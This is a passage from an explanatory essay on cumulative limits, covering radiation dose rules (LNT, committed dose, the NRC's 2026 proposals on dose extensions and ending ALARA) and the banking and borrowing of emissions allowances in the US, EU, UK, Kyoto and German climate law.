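effective dose = sum over organs of (organ weight × dose to that organ)

The result is in sieverts, and one sievert is 100 rem. Suppose a worker breathes in dust that delivers 0.01 gray of alpha radiation to the lungs. The lung dose is 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 sieverts, or 20 rem, and the effective dose is 20 × 0.12 = 2.4 rem. Gamma rays from a nearby pipe also deliver 0.01 gray evenly to the whole body, which adds 1 rem. The worker has used 3.4 rem of the 5 rem annual limit.

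A weighted total can hide a large dose to one organ. With a weight of 0.03, the thyroid alone could receive 167 rem in a year before the effective dose reached 5 rem. US rules therefore also limit the dose to any single organ to 50 rem a year, with a lower limit for the lens of the eye.

The weights are estimates, and scientists revise them. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) now gives the thyroid a weight of 0.04, so 10 rem to the thyroid counts as 0.4 rem under its method and 0.3 rem under the US one. In July 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed letting employers choose the newer methods. The same worker's record would then contain both old and new figures, and the NRC would follow ICRP advice to add them without recalculating the old ones. This makes the sum slightly inconsistent but avoids reopening decades of records. An employer that invented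 its own weights could add the results to other doses only on terms the NRC had approved.

### Cancer and tissue damage

High doses of radiation can burn skin and cloud the lens of the eye. This damage appears only above a threshold and gets worse as the dose rises, so a regulator can set a limit below the threshold and expect to prevent it altogether. Cancer has no known threshold, and a larger dose makes it more likely but not more severe.

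For cancer, regulators assume a straight line. With the risk figure that the NRC uses in its proposal, the formula is:

added chance of dying from cancer = 0.05% × dose in rem

A year at the 5 rem limit adds 0.25 percentage points to a person's risk of dying from cancer, so forty years at the limit would add 10 points to an American's baseline risk of roughly 20%. The formula has no term for when a dose was received, so a dose from thirty years ago counts as much as one from last week. (Radiation is more dangerous to the young, but the annual limit is the same for all adults.) Dose therefore accumulates in this formula like the metal in the pond, which never breaks down, and the natural limit for it is a lifetime cap.

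It can be hard for a regulator to decide which kind of harm it is dealing with, as in the case of radiation damage to the eye. US rules allow the lens 15 rem a year. The ICRP now puts the threshold for cataracts at about 50 rem, and a US advisory council has recommended cutting the annual limit to 5 rem. The NRC decided to keep the limit at 15 for now, calling the findings preliminary and noting that the annual limit is less than half the threshold. But that compares one year's dose with a threshold that may apply to the total dose. If damage to the lens accumulates, a worker who received the limit every year would pass 50 rem in the fourth year. Some research also suggests that cataracts may have no threshold at all.

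### The dispute over small doses

The straight-line assumption is called the linear no-threshold model, or LNT. Much of its support comes from survivors of the atomic bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, whose added risk of solid cancers is proportional to dose down to about 10 rem. Below that, ordinary variation in cancer rates makes any effect hard to see.

A rough calculation shows why deaths from small doses are hard to detect. If 1,000 workers each receive 1 rem, the model predicts half an extra death. About 200 of them will die of cancer anyway, and that number typically varies by 13 by chance. Among a million workers at the same dose, the model predicts 500 extra deaths, and the chance variation is about 400. Even then, a small difference in how much the workers smoke could hide the effect or be mistaken for it.

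Opponents of the LNT model argue that cells repair small amounts of damage, so the true risk at low doses may be smaller than it predicts, or zero. Some also claim that small doses are good for people, an idea called hormesis. In 2015 the NRC received three petitions to abandon LNT. Among other changes, the petitioners wanted to raise the limit for workers to 10 rem a year and the limit for the public to the same level. The NRC refused in 2021, noting that no authoritative scientific body supported hormesis as a basis for regulation.

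In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider the linear no-threshold (LNT) model. Zhang (2026), in *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards*, reports that the order described LNT as lacking a "sound scientific basis". The NRC reconsidered the model and kept it, saying in its proposal that no alternative has enough scientific support to be used in regulation. It cites Gilbert and colleagues (2020), who concluded that if a threshold exists, it is no higher than 1 rem. A threshold would also require cells to repair all damage from doses below it, which NRC staff considered unlikely in 2012.

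Newer evidence comes from very large groups of nuclear workers. Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026) describes two continuing studies, the International Nuclear Workers Study and the Million Person Study. Their results so far support a straight-line relationship between total dose and the risk of some cancers, even at low doses. These studies are better evidence about workers than data from the bomb survivors, because workers receive their doses slowly, but they still can't settle what happens at a few thousandths of a rem.

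The bomb survivors received their doses almost at once, and the same dose spread over years probably does less harm, so scientists divide the risk per rem by a "dose and dose-rate effectiveness factor". If the data from high doses imply a risk of 0.1% per rem, a factor of 2 lowers it to 0.05%, and a factor of 1.5 lowers it to 0.067%. Experts disagree about the factor, and choosing one takes judgement. Even after this correction, the line has no threshold, so doses received slowly still add up.

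How long a dose should count toward a worker's total depends on whether the linear no-threshold (LNT) model is right. If it is, every past dose still adds to the worker's risk, and an annual limit controls the lifetime total only indirectly. An annual limit would be enough if the body fully repaired each year's damage, because earlier doses would then be irrelevant.

### How the lifetime limit disappeared

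Until the early 1990s, NRC rules included the lifetime formula described earlier, which allowed a worker aged N a total of 5(N − 18) rem. In some ways it was looser than today's annual limit. Someone who started radiation work at 40 had an immediate allowance of 110 rem and could receive up to 3 rem a quarter, or 120 rem in ten years, compared with 50 today. The 1975 table reproduced by OSHA has the same flexibility. Its limit is 5 rem when planning a year's work, but 10 to 15 rem when reviewing a past year.

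In 1991 the NRC replaced the lifetime formula with a limit of 5 rem a year, chosen so that a worker's risk of dying from radiation-induced cancer would roughly equal the risk of death in other industries. Some employers asked why they should record lifetime totals that were no longer limited. The NRC kept lifetime recordkeeping, replying in the Federal Register (1991) that federal guidance still recommended keeping cumulative records and giving them to workers.

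Around the same time, the ICRP cut its recommended limit from 5 rem a year to the five-year limit described earlier, which averages 2 rem a year. The NRC declined to adopt the change. In 2012, its staff proposed working towards a lower limit, and the commissioners rejected that too.

The table shows the highest dose that each rule permits, in rem. The forty-year column is for a career from age 18 to 58.

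| Rule | In one year | In five years | In forty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC rules before the 1991 change | 12 | 60 | 200 |
| NRC rules since | 5 | 25 | 200 |
| ICRP recommendation | 5 | 10 | 80 |

Only workers with enough unused allowance could reach the first two figures in the top row. If a country counts the ICRP's five years in fixed blocks, the limit has the same loophole as the workshop's calendar-year cap, and a worker could receive 20 rem in four years.

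In 2022 NASA set a career radiation limit of 600 millisieverts (60 rem) for every astronaut, regardless of age or sex. It based the figure on an average 3% risk of a 35-year-old woman dying from radiation-induced cancer. A worker on Earth who received the full US annual limit every year would reach 60 rem in twelve years. A career cap is much easier to run for astronauts than for contract welders, who may work at several plants in a year, because NASA has few astronauts and keeps their records itself.

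### Charging future doses to the year of intake

Some radioactive material stays in the body for decades. A worker who inhales plutonium today will still be receiving a dose from it after retiring, and nobody can do much to stop it. US rules therefore require the employer to count the *committed dose*, the total dose the material will deliver over the 50 years after intake, in the year the worker took it in.

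Suppose a worker swallows something that will deliver 0.1 rem a year for 50 years. The committed dose is 5 rem, which uses up the whole limit for the year of the intake. The next year, none of that dose counts toward the limit, so the worker has a full 5 rem available again, even though the material is still delivering 0.1 rem a year.

If employers counted each year's dose only in the year the worker received it, the same worker could take in 50 times as much radioactive material. The first year's dose would be 5 rem, exactly at the limit, but the material would deliver another 5 rem in every later year, for a total of 250 rem over 50 years. From the second year onwards, the worker would have no allowance left for any radiation work, and the employer would have learned of the problem too late to prevent it.

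Counting the whole dose at once also assigns it to the employer responsible. If the worker changes jobs, the new employer doesn't lose part of the worker's allowance because of the old employer's accident, and the old employer can't avoid having the dose counted against it by letting the worker go.

A worker who inhales plutonium at 60 probably won't live another 50 years, so the method assigns too high a dose. The method also relies on a model of how a standard adult body absorbs and excretes the material. For substances that disappear quickly, such as iodine-131, which loses half its radioactivity every eight days, the committed dose is almost the same as the dose in the first year.

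To make the rule usable, the NRC converts it into an air concentration for each substance. It calculates the largest amount of the substance an adult may take in during a year, then divides that amount by 2,400 cubic metres, the volume of air a standard worker breathes in 2,000 working hours. A technician can check the concentration with an air sampler long before anyone's yearly total is known.

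The same choice arises whenever an action has delayed harms or expenses. If a purchasing agent signs a five-year lease, the company can charge the first month's rent to the agent's budget or all sixty months. Charging only the first month would let the agent sign sixty leases with a budget that covers only one.

### When records are missing

A new employer has to count the doses that a worker received elsewhere that year. If the records are missing, the 1991 rule requires the employer to reduce the worker's remaining limit by 1.25 rem, a quarter of the annual 5 rem, for each calendar quarter without records.

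The Federal Register gives the example of an experienced worker who joins a company on July 1 without any records. Two quarters are missing, so the limit for the rest of the year is:

5 − (2 × 1.25) = 2.5 rem

The limit goes back up if the records arrive and show a lower dose. If all four quarters are missing, none of the limit is left, and the employer has to treat the worker like a member of the public.

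Before 1991, employers had to write the assumed dose into the worker's permanent record. Some of them objected to recording "fictitious" doses, partly because researchers use those records to study cancer. Overstated doses make radiation look safer than it is, because the same number of cancers appears to come from more radiation. The NRC accepted the objection. An employer now deducts the assumed dose when deciding how much work to allow, but records only that the data are missing.

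This gives both the worker and the employer a reason to find the records, but it doesn't quite assume the worst case. US rules have no quarterly limit for most workers, so the worker in the example could have received all 5 rem between January and March. Another 2.5 rem at the new job would bring the year's total to 7.5 rem. A fully cautious rule would allow no further dose until the records arrived, but then a delay at the old company could keep someone out of work for months.

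A worker with two jobs at once raises a similar problem. The NRC suggested that the two employers agree on how to split the limit, for instance by each keeping the worker's dose below half of it. It also considered a "passport" that would carry a worker's dose history from job to job, as in Japan. But the NRC has no authority over individual workers, so it left employers responsible for keeping the records.

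### The 2026 proposal: using old allowance

The NRC's proposal would let workers exceed the annual limit by using dose they had not received in earlier years, much as companies can bank emission allowances. An employer would add up a worker's dose for the current year and the four years before it, and subtract the total from 25 rem. The worker could then receive the remainder, as long as the dose for the current year stayed within 10 rem, twice the annual limit. The employer would have to approve the extra dose in writing beforehand and tell the worker about the risks. Minors and workers who had declared a pregnancy would not be eligible.

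The table follows two imaginary workers, Ruth and Carl, over six years. Doses are in rem.

| Year | Ruth | Carl |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 6 | 10 | 5 |
| Total, years 1–5 | 14 | 25 |
| Total, years 2–6 | 23 | 30 |

Before year 5, Ruth has 21 of her 25 rem unused and can take 10. In year 6, her last four years add up to 13, which leaves 12, so she can take 10 again. Carl has 10 rem available in year 5 and uses it all. By year 6, his last four years add up to 25, so he can't have another extension. But he can still receive the ordinary 5 rem because, under the proposed rule, dose from an extension doesn't count against later annual limits. His five-year total reaches 30 rem, although the extension was supposed to keep workers within 25. The NRC could close this gap by applying the 25 rem test every year after an extension.

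At most, a worker could receive 10 rem in each of the first two years of a career and 5 rem in each year after that, for a total of 35 rem in the first five years. This would be possible even without previous radiation work, because earlier years with no dose count as unused allowance. Over forty years, however, the highest possible total would rise only from 200 rem to 210.

A "planned special exposure", which has a lifetime cap of 25 rem, allows a worker to receive up to twice the annual limit in a year. But the employer must first establish the worker's lifetime dose history, and must report the exposure to the NRC. The NRC says it has never received such a report since the rule began in 1991.

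The new extension would require only five years of dose history, and its allowance would keep renewing. A worker who received 10 rem in two years out of every five, and 1 rem in the other three, would exceed the annual limit by a total of 80 rem over forty years, whereas the rule for planned special exposures would have capped the excess at 25 rem.

The NRC argues that the annual limit is a portion of an acceptable lifetime total and was never a line between safe and unsafe, so exceeding it in one year does little harm if the worker receives less in other years. Employers now avoid exceeding it by adding shielding or bringing in more workers, which takes time and money. LNT supports part of this argument. If a repair will deliver 20 rem in total, the expected number of cancer deaths is 0.01 whether two workers receive 10 rem each or four receive 5 rem each. But using fewer workers puts more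 of the risk on each of them, and limiting individual risk is one of the main purposes of a dose limit.

Nicole Martinez, a health physicist at Clemson University and a member of the ICRP, told Nuclear News that a year above 5 rem didn't necessarily worry her, but she objected to extending the annual limit without considering the worker's lifetime exposure. The NRC says that lifetime exposure isn't practical to measure. That is a weak answer from an agency whose annual limit is based on a lifetime total, although tracking temporary workers across many employers is certainly harder than tracking astronauts. The small rise in the theoretical maximum doesn't remove the concern either. Hardly any workers come close to 5 rem a year now, so most workers' actual doses could rise a great deal before reaching any limit.

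The proposal is not yet in force. Public comments closed on August 31. A September timetable from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) lists February 17, 2027, as the planned date for the final rule. In July the Alliance had listed December 31, 2026.

### The public's hourly limit

The NRC also wants to delete a rate limit, which caps radiation from external sources in areas open to the public at 2 millirem in any hour. (A millirem is a thousandth of a rem.) A separate limit caps the dose a member of the public may receive from a licensed site at 100 millirem a year. The NRC says the hourly limit adds no safety, because even receiving the whole 100 millirem at once would do minimal harm.

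Dropping the hourly limit is sound as far as health is concerned. At such low doses, the harm depends on the total dose, so spreading it over more time gains little. But the hourly limit also works as an early warning. An inspector with a handheld meter can find a badly shielded wall in an afternoon, while checking the annual limit means estimating how many hours people spend beside the wall. At 50 millirem an hour, someone would reach the annual limit in two hours, before most employers had calculated the total dose. The NRC would let employers keep hourly limits voluntarily.

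### Replacing "as low as reasonably achievable"

The most disputed change would end ALARA, the duty to keep doses that are already below the limits "as low as reasonably achievable". ALARA follows from LNT, because if every dose carries some risk, avoiding one is worth some effort even when the worker is well within the limit. It is also a large part of why actual doses are so low.

The NRC would replace it with a "graded approach", in which certain doses trigger certain duties. The NRC gives these examples for workers:

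| Expected dose in a year | What the employer must do |
|---|---|
| Above 0.1 rem | Train the worker in radiation safety |
| Above 0.5 rem | Monitor the worker's individual dose |
| Above 5 rem | Use a dose extension or a planned special exposure |

Apart from the extension, these duties already exist in some form. They determine when an employer must train and monitor workers, but don't by themselves require a lower dose. The NRC plans to offer cost-based guidance on lowering doses. One acceptable test would be whether a protective measure costs more than $5,200 for each rem it prevents across all workers. A shield that saves ten workers 0.3 rem each prevents 3 rem. At $15,000, it costs $5,000 per rem, which is below the threshold. At $20,000, it costs about $6,700 per rem, so the employer could leave it out and let the workers receive the dose.

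The NRC's main complaint about ALARA is that employers can't tell when they have reduced doses enough. Employers differ widely in what they will spend to prevent a rem, and most spend well above the NRC's figure. Fear of penalties encourages them to reduce doses even when doing so is unreasonable. In announcing the proposal, the NRC (2026) said that keeping ALARA can add costs without a measurable safety benefit. It expects the full package of changes to save the industry about $9.5 million a year. The Department of Energy has already dropped ALARA from its rules, and Zhang reports that it did so without asking for public comment.

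Critics say the NRC still accepts the science but rejects what follows from it. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026), the physicist Edwin Lyman argues that the proposal would expose workers and the public to more radiation just to save the industry money. It would raise the standard for radioactive releases from 10 millirem a year to 25, which could affect people near nuclear sites.

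A regulator can accept the linear no-threshold model without trying to prevent every dose, because a small risk can be real and still cost too much to remove. A published price per rem is clearer than the word "reasonable". But the NRC would put that price in its guidance, and the proposed rule itself requires employers only to keep doses within the limits. An employer whose workers all received 4.9 rem a year could argue that it had complied, even if it could have reduced their doses cheaply.

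Amir Bahadori, a health physicist at Kansas State University, told Nuclear News that people have consistently misinterpreted ALARA, but called the expected savings "quite small". If doses rose even slightly, workers might ask for enough extra pay to cancel out the savings. Martinez worried that employers might instead reward workers for accepting higher doses. Workers would then have a financial reason to use up the allowance they had saved by staying safe.

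## Saving unused allowance and borrowing from later periods

Companies in emissions markets have saved unused allowances for decades, and the NRC now wants to let radiation workers similarly use dose allowance left over from earlier years. Regulators are much warier of borrowing, because a borrower may never repay.

### The cheapest timing

Suppose a company would emit 100 tonnes in each of two periods, ten years apart, if there were no limit. A regulator allows it 100 tonnes in total and issues 50 allowances for each period. In each period, the first tonne of cuts costs $1, the second $2, and so on. The company can earn 50% on its money between the two periods (a little over 4% a year), so it can cover a $60 cost in the second period by setting aside $40 in the first.

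| | Tonnes cut, first period | Tonnes cut, second period | Total cost, first-period dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| No banking or borrowing | 50 | 50 | 2,125 |
| Free banking and borrowing | 40 | 60 | 2,040 |

The second plan is the cheapest because the last tonne cut in each period costs the same in today's money. The fortieth tonne cut in the first period costs $40, and the sixtieth tonne cut in the second period costs $60, which is also worth $40 today. To follow this plan, the company borrows 10 allowances from the second period.

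Rubin (1996), in *A Model of Intertemporal Emission Trading, Banking, and Borrowing*, worked this out for a whole market in continuous time. If companies may bank and borrow freely and settle their accounts at the end, they meet the total at the lowest cost, and the price of an allowance rises at the rate of interest. In the example, it rises by 50%, from $40 to $60. If companies want to borrow but the regulator bans it, the price rises more slowly, and in the example it stays at $50.

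The regulator could also have issued 70 allowances in the first period and 30 in the second. The company would still cut 40 tonnes and then 60, but it would bank 10 allowances instead of borrowing 10. If the company can bank and borrow freely, the timing of the regulator's allowances doesn't affect its emissions. *The Dynamics of Pollution Permits* (Hasegawa and Salant, 2015), a review of this research, points out that the timing can matter a great deal if the company can't borrow.

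Banking also gives a cap some of the flexibility of a tax. In one set of simulations that Hasegawa and Salant review, a market with banking did about as well as a tax for the first 10 to 20 years, when companies were less likely to run out of saved allowances.

### When the cheapest timing does more damage

Rubin's result covers only what companies spend. Suppose the pollutant soon washes away, and in each period the first tonne emitted does $1 of damage, the second $2, and so on. If the company emits 50 tonnes in each period, the damage comes to $2,125 in first-period dollars. If it borrows 10 allowances, it emits 60 tonnes and then 40, and the damage rises to about $2,377. Borrowing saves the company $85 but does about $252 more damage to everyone else.

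Kling and Rubin (1997), in *Bankable permits for the control of environmental pollution*, showed that this is a general problem. Companies prefer to pay later, so they tend to put off their cuts and do too much damage early on. They proposed charging interest on borrowed allowances, paid in allowances. In the example, a company that borrows one allowance would have to give back 1.5. Borrowing one would save the company $50 now, but cutting an extra 1.5 tonnes later would cost it about $75, which is worth $50 today. The company would gain nothing by borrowing, so it would cut 50 tonnes in each period.

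The same interest applies to savings, so a company that saves 10 allowances can later use 15. That may be acceptable for a pollutant that washes away, but it violates a cumulative cap, because total emissions rise from 100 tonnes to 105. Kling and Rubin also warned that their scheme suits only pollutants whose damage follows a simple pattern that stays the same over time.

Leiby and Rubin (2001) extended the idea to pollutants that accumulate. They set the exchange rate by comparing all the future damage from a tonne emitted now with all the future damage from a tonne emitted later. For two periods, this works out as:

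allowances to repay for each one borrowed = (1 − d) + (1 + r) × h / D

Here d is the share of the pollutant that disappears between the periods, and r is the interest earned between them. h is the damage, in dollars, that a tonne emitted in the first period does before the second begins. D is the damage, in second-period dollars, that a tonne emitted in the second period does. The table uses r = 0.5 and D = $60.

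| Pollutant | d | h | Allowances to repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing disappears, no early damage | 0 | $0 | 1 |
| Nothing disappears, some early damage | 0 | $10 | 1.25 |
| Half disappears, some early damage | 0.5 | $10 | 0.75 |
| Everything disappears, same damage in each period | 1 | $60 | 1.5 |

The last row is Kling and Rubin's case. In the third row, borrowers repay less than they took because half of what they emitted is gone before the second period begins. Carbon dioxide is close to the cases in the first two rows, so borrowers should repay one for one, or somewhat more because earlier warming is harder to adapt to.

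Few regulators could calculate such a rate with confidence. Leiby and Rubin admit that the calculation requires knowing how damage will change over time and what cuts will cost across the whole industry. A regulator who knew that might prefer to issue the right number of allowances in each period and forbid banking and borrowing.

### The Acid Rain Program

The US Acid Rain Program, which began in 1995, capped sulphur dioxide emissions from power stations. Plants could bank unused allowances without limit but could not borrow from future years. The first phase, which ran until 1999, covered the dirtiest plants and set fairly generous limits. From 2000 the programme covered most other plants too, and the limits became much tighter.

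The programme issued more allowances early on than later, much like issuing 70 and then 30, and companies responded by saving some of the early ones. In the first phase they received 38.1 million allowances, each good for one ton, used 26.4 million and banked the other 11.65 million, or about 30%. Without the programme, the same plants would probably have emitted about 48 million tons. The cap therefore required cuts of about 10 million tons, and the companies cut more than twice that amount.

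Companies began to use their saved allowances in 2000, and for the next few years they emitted more than the new allowances alone would have permitted. Some observers thought companies had saved too much, but the amount seems to have been close to what would minimize costs, given how allowance prices behaved.

Banking probably helped the environment here. It brought millions of tons of cuts forward by several years, so the air was cleaner sooner and less acid built up in lakes and soils. Emissions after 2000 were higher as a result, but companies spread the extra emissions over a number of years.

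A company that saves allowances also takes a risk, because it depends on the government to honour them later. In 2011 EPA set up stricter markets that didn't accept the old allowances, and the remaining saved allowances became almost worthless.

### Discounted withdrawals in the NOx Budget Program

A large bank of saved allowances is more worrying when bursts of emissions do extra harm. Nitrogen oxides (NOx) help to form ozone, the main ingredient of summer smog, and people with asthma suffer most on the smoggiest days. If power companies saved allowances for several years and used them all in one hot summer, the air could become dangerous even though total emissions stayed within the cap.

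The NOx Budget Program, which covered power stations and large industrial boilers in the eastern United States from 2003 to 2008, tried to prevent this with a rule called progressive flow control. The rule took effect when the total bank exceeded 10% of the next summer's budget. Regulators then divided that 10% by the size of the bank to get the share of each company's savings that it could use at full value. Each remaining saved allowance covered only half a ton.

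Suppose the budget for a summer is 500,000 tons and companies have banked 200,000 allowances. Ten per cent of the budget is 50,000, a quarter of the bank, so a company with 1,000 saved allowances can use 250 of them at full value. The other 750 count for half and cover 375 tons. If every company used all its savings, emissions that summer would be 125,000 tons over the budget, instead of 200,000.

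Hasegawa and Salant's review lists this rule as a "quantity tax" on banked permits. The tax discouraged sudden withdrawals but didn't cap them. In the example, emissions could still exceed the budget by 25%. The rule also made saving less attractive, because the value of a company's savings depended on how much others would bank, which it couldn't know in advance.

### The EU's surplus

In the first phase of the EU Emissions Trading System, from 2005 to 2007, governments issued too many allowances, and companies couldn't carry the unused ones into the second phase, so by the end of 2007 an allowance cost almost nothing.

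From 2008, companies could bank allowances for later phases. Then the financial crisis cut industrial output, and companies needed far fewer allowances than governments had planned. They also bought cheap credits from projects abroad. By 2013 the surplus had reached about 2.1 billion allowances, more than a full year of emissions, and the price had fallen below €5. It didn't fall to zero again, because companies expected to need the allowances eventually, but such a low price gave them little reason to invest in cleaner equipment.

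Much of this surplus came from the recession, but its owners had the same right to use it as companies that had cut their emissions deliberately. The EU responded with the Market Stability Reserve, which has operated since 2019. The campaign group Carbon Market Watch (2026) explains that the European Commission calculates each year how many unused allowances are in circulation. That number determines how many allowances governments will hold back from auctions, or add to them, over the next year.

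| Unused allowances in circulation | What happens |
|---|---|
| More than 1,096 million | 24% of the surplus goes into the reserve |
| 833 to 1,096 million | Everything above 833 million goes into the reserve |
| 400 to 833 million | Nothing |
| Less than 400 million | The reserve releases 100 million |

The 2025 surplus was 1,023,494,202 allowances, according to The Brussels Times' *EU carbon market surplus triggers permit reduction, cutting auction volumes*. Governments are withholding the amount above 833 million, 190.5 million allowances, from auctions over the twelve months from September 2026. Carbon Pulse's *EU’s Market Stability Reserve to withdraw another 190.5 mln allowances from ETS* (2026) reports that this is 85 million fewer than the year before.

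The reserve reduces the supply of new allowances, so companies have to use up more of their savings, but it takes nothing from their accounts. At first it only postponed auctions, and the total number of allowances stayed the same. Since 2023, the EU has cancelled whatever the reserve holds above a threshold, currently 400 million. It has now cancelled more than 3 billion allowances, about three times the remaining surplus.

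Cancelling allowances means that a company's emission cuts can lower total emissions. Under a fixed cap, if a steelworks closes a furnace and emits 1,000 tonnes less, someone else can use the spare allowances. At the current surplus, those 1,000 unused allowances lead governments to auction 1,000 fewer. If the EU then cancels that many from the reserve, total emissions fall by 1,000 tonnes.

### The 2026 reform

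In April 2026 the Commission proposed to stop the cancellations and keep all the allowances in the reserve as a buffer, according to Enerdata's *EU Commission seeks to reinforce ETS stability with MSR changes* (2026). It presented this as a response to high and volatile energy prices. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens carbon market rules but keeps controversial invalidation tool* (2026) reports that national governments and the European Parliament agreed on a compromise on October 20, which keeps the cancellations but raises the threshold from 400 million to 700 million allowances. Parliament backed the deal on November 24 by 403 votes to 78, with 146 abstentions, according to Votemap's *A higher threshold for cancelling allowances in the ETS reserve*. The new threshold applies once both institutions have formally adopted it.

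Suppose the reserve holds 400 million allowances and takes in this year's 190.5 million. Under the old rule the EU would cancel all 190.5 million, but under the new one it would cancel none because the reserve would still hold less than 700 million. The reform therefore keeps up to 300 million allowances that the EU would otherwise have cancelled. Companies can't use them while they remain in the reserve, but a later shortage or rule change could put them back on the market.

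The rules may well change again, because the Commission proposed a wider reform in July. According to the think tank Sandbag (2026), the reform would raise the cap and change how the reserve works. The Oeko-Institut's *Out of balance* adds that it would change how the Commission calculates the surplus. It would also let companies buy up to 260 million additional allowances, and the revenue would pay for emission cuts abroad.

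### Britain's carbon budgets

Britain limits its greenhouse gas emissions with five-year budgets under the *Climate Change Act 2008*. If the country emits less than a budget allows, ministers may add some or all of the unused amount to the next budget. They must first consult the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland and take advice from the Climate Change Committee, an independent body that also recommends the size of each budget.

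The third budget, for 2018 to 2022, was 2,544 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. Britain's recorded emissions were 2,153 million tonnes, leaving a surplus of 391 million tonnes, which is about 15% of the budget and almost a full year of British emissions.

The Committee examined the sources of the surplus. Roughly half came from an EU emissions cap that was tighter than the Committee had expected, according to Gabbatiss (2024) in *UK emissions could rise by 15% if government uses 'surplus' to weaken climate goal*, a Carbon Brief report. Until 2020, Britain's accounts used its share of that cap for power stations and heavy industry, so a lower cap reduced the recorded total whatever those sites actually emitted. Most of the rest came from weak economic growth and the pandemic, when people travelled less. Britain was behind schedule in most sectors other than electricity, including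 transport and the heating of buildings.

The fourth budget, for 2023 to 2027, is 1,950 million tonnes. Adding the whole surplus would have raised it to 2,341 million, 188 million more than Britain had emitted in the previous five years. The Committee calculated that emissions could then have risen by up to 15% from their 2022 level without breaking the law. To get back on course for the fifth budget, Britain would have had to cut emissions about twice as fast as the government was planning.

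In its *Advice on the Third Carbon Budget carry-over*, the Committee gave "unequivocal" advice against carrying any of the surplus forward. It had calculated the budgets assuming no surplus would be carried forward. The fourth budget was also already too loose, because Parliament had set it before the 2050 goal changed from an 80% cut in emissions to net zero.

There is also a reasonable case for letting governments bank a surplus whatever its cause. Banking is meant to encourage early action, and a government that expects to lose any surplus has less reason to beat its target. The cause of a cut also doesn't matter for a gas that accumulates. Preventing a tonne of carbon dioxide emissions through a lockdown has the same effect on the total in the air as preventing a tonne by insulating homes.

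But that argument is strongest when the budgets add up to the right total, and Britain's did not. Much of the surplus also didn't result from anyone's effort, so giving it up did little to discourage future effort. Cancelling it was a simple way to correct a budget that was too large.

Ministers accepted the advice and rejected the rollover. The UK government's *UK overachieves another carbon emissions target and rejects rollover* announced the decision on May 21, 2024, ten days before the legal deadline. In 2019, ministers had carried 88 million tonnes of unused allowance from the second budget into the third against the Committee's advice, but they later told the Committee they wouldn't use it, according to the Committee's *Future emissions targets must not be loosened*. In 2024, the government expected to emit less than the fourth budget allows as well. The deadline for deciding whether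 to carry over any surplus from that budget is May 2029.

### Britain's 1% limit on borrowing

Ministers can also borrow from the next budget, but only up to 1% of it. For the third budget, the limit was 19.5 million tonnes, which is a little over two weeks of emissions and a twentieth of what they could have banked.

The amount borrowed is subtracted from the later budget. *Section 17*, the official notes on this part of the Act, explains that ministers can decide to borrow as late as May 31 in the second year after a period ends. By then they know whether they have missed the target, so they can borrow to meet a budget that the country would otherwise have missed, although the 1% limit means this works only if emissions were very slightly over the budget.

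A future Parliament could repeal the Act, in which case any emissions that ministers had borrowed would no longer count against a later budget. Section 17 was unchanged as of August 2026, and in June the House of Commons approved a seventh budget, centred on 2040 (Holder, 2026, *'A decisive moment'*), but the Conservatives and Reform UK opposed it. The Conservatives have promised to repeal the whole Act if they win the next election, for reasons that Ward (2025) criticises in *Badenoch makes false claims in attack on Climate Change Act*. Andrew Bowie, a Conservative MP, had a repeal motion scheduled for September 2 (UK Parliament, 2026, *Ten Minute Rule Motion*).

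### The Kyoto penalty

The Kyoto Protocol gave richer countries emissions limits for 2008 to 2012. Godal and Klaassen (2003) describe how its rules let countries bank unused permits for the next period but restricted borrowing through a "restoration rate". For every tonne a country emitted over its limit, it would lose 1.3 tonnes from its limit in the next period. It would also have to submit a plan for getting back within its limit, and it couldn't sell permits in the meantime.

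Over five years, an extra 30% works out at about 5.4% interest a year. This looked like a sensible interest rate for borrowing, close to the one implied by Kling and Rubin's theory. The penalty failed because each country had to agree to its own limit for the next period. A country that expected to lose 130 million tonnes could ask for a limit 130 million tonnes higher, which would fully offset the penalty.

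A country could also refuse a new limit. Canada was on course to far exceed its limit when it announced in December 2011 that it would leave the Kyoto Protocol. Its environment minister said that staying in and buying enough permits would cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars. Japan, Russia and New Zealand remained members but took on no limits for the second period. Under the Protocol, binding penalties required a formal amendment, which countries never adopted.

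A higher deduction rate wouldn't have helped, because losing 2 tonnes of later allowance for every tonne over the limit would have given Canada even more reason to leave the Kyoto Protocol. The second period ended in 2020 and no third followed, so a country that exceeded its limit in the second period had no later limit from which the excess could be deducted.

### The German ruling

Germany's 2019 climate law required emissions to fall 55% below 1990 levels by 2030, but said little about how fast they should fall after that. A group of mostly young people challenged the law in the Federal Constitutional Court, which ruled partly in their favour in March 2021.

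The court used an estimate from the government's environmental advisers that Germany could emit another 6.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020 onwards, an amount consistent with about a two-in-three chance of keeping warming to 1.75°C. The emissions that the law allowed up to 2030 would have left less than 1 billion tonnes, enough for about two years at the pace permitted for 2030.

Almost everything people do still involves some emissions, including driving, heating a home and running a business. The court reasoned that if Germany used most of its budget before 2030, a later government might have to restrict these activities suddenly and severely. The 2019 law therefore already threatened people's future freedom, even though any restrictions were years away. The court said one generation may not use up a large part of the budget while making relatively little effort to cut emissions,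 if this leaves the next with a drastic burden.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court required lawmakers to set out in more detail how emissions would fall after 2030, so that people and companies would have time to prepare. It left the 2030 target in place and didn't order the government to keep within the estimated budget of 6.7 billion tonnes. It accepted that the estimate was uncertain, partly because no treaty divides the global budget among countries. Within months, lawmakers went further than the court required, raising the 2030 target to 65% and moving the date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045.

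On this view, heavy early use of a fixed budget is a form of borrowing, even when no rule defines it that way. Nobody in Germany had formally taken an allowance from the 2030s, but if the total is fixed, every extra tonne emitted before 2030 leaves one less for afterwards. Some of the people who will have to manage with less were too young to vote when the law was passed.

### Who repays

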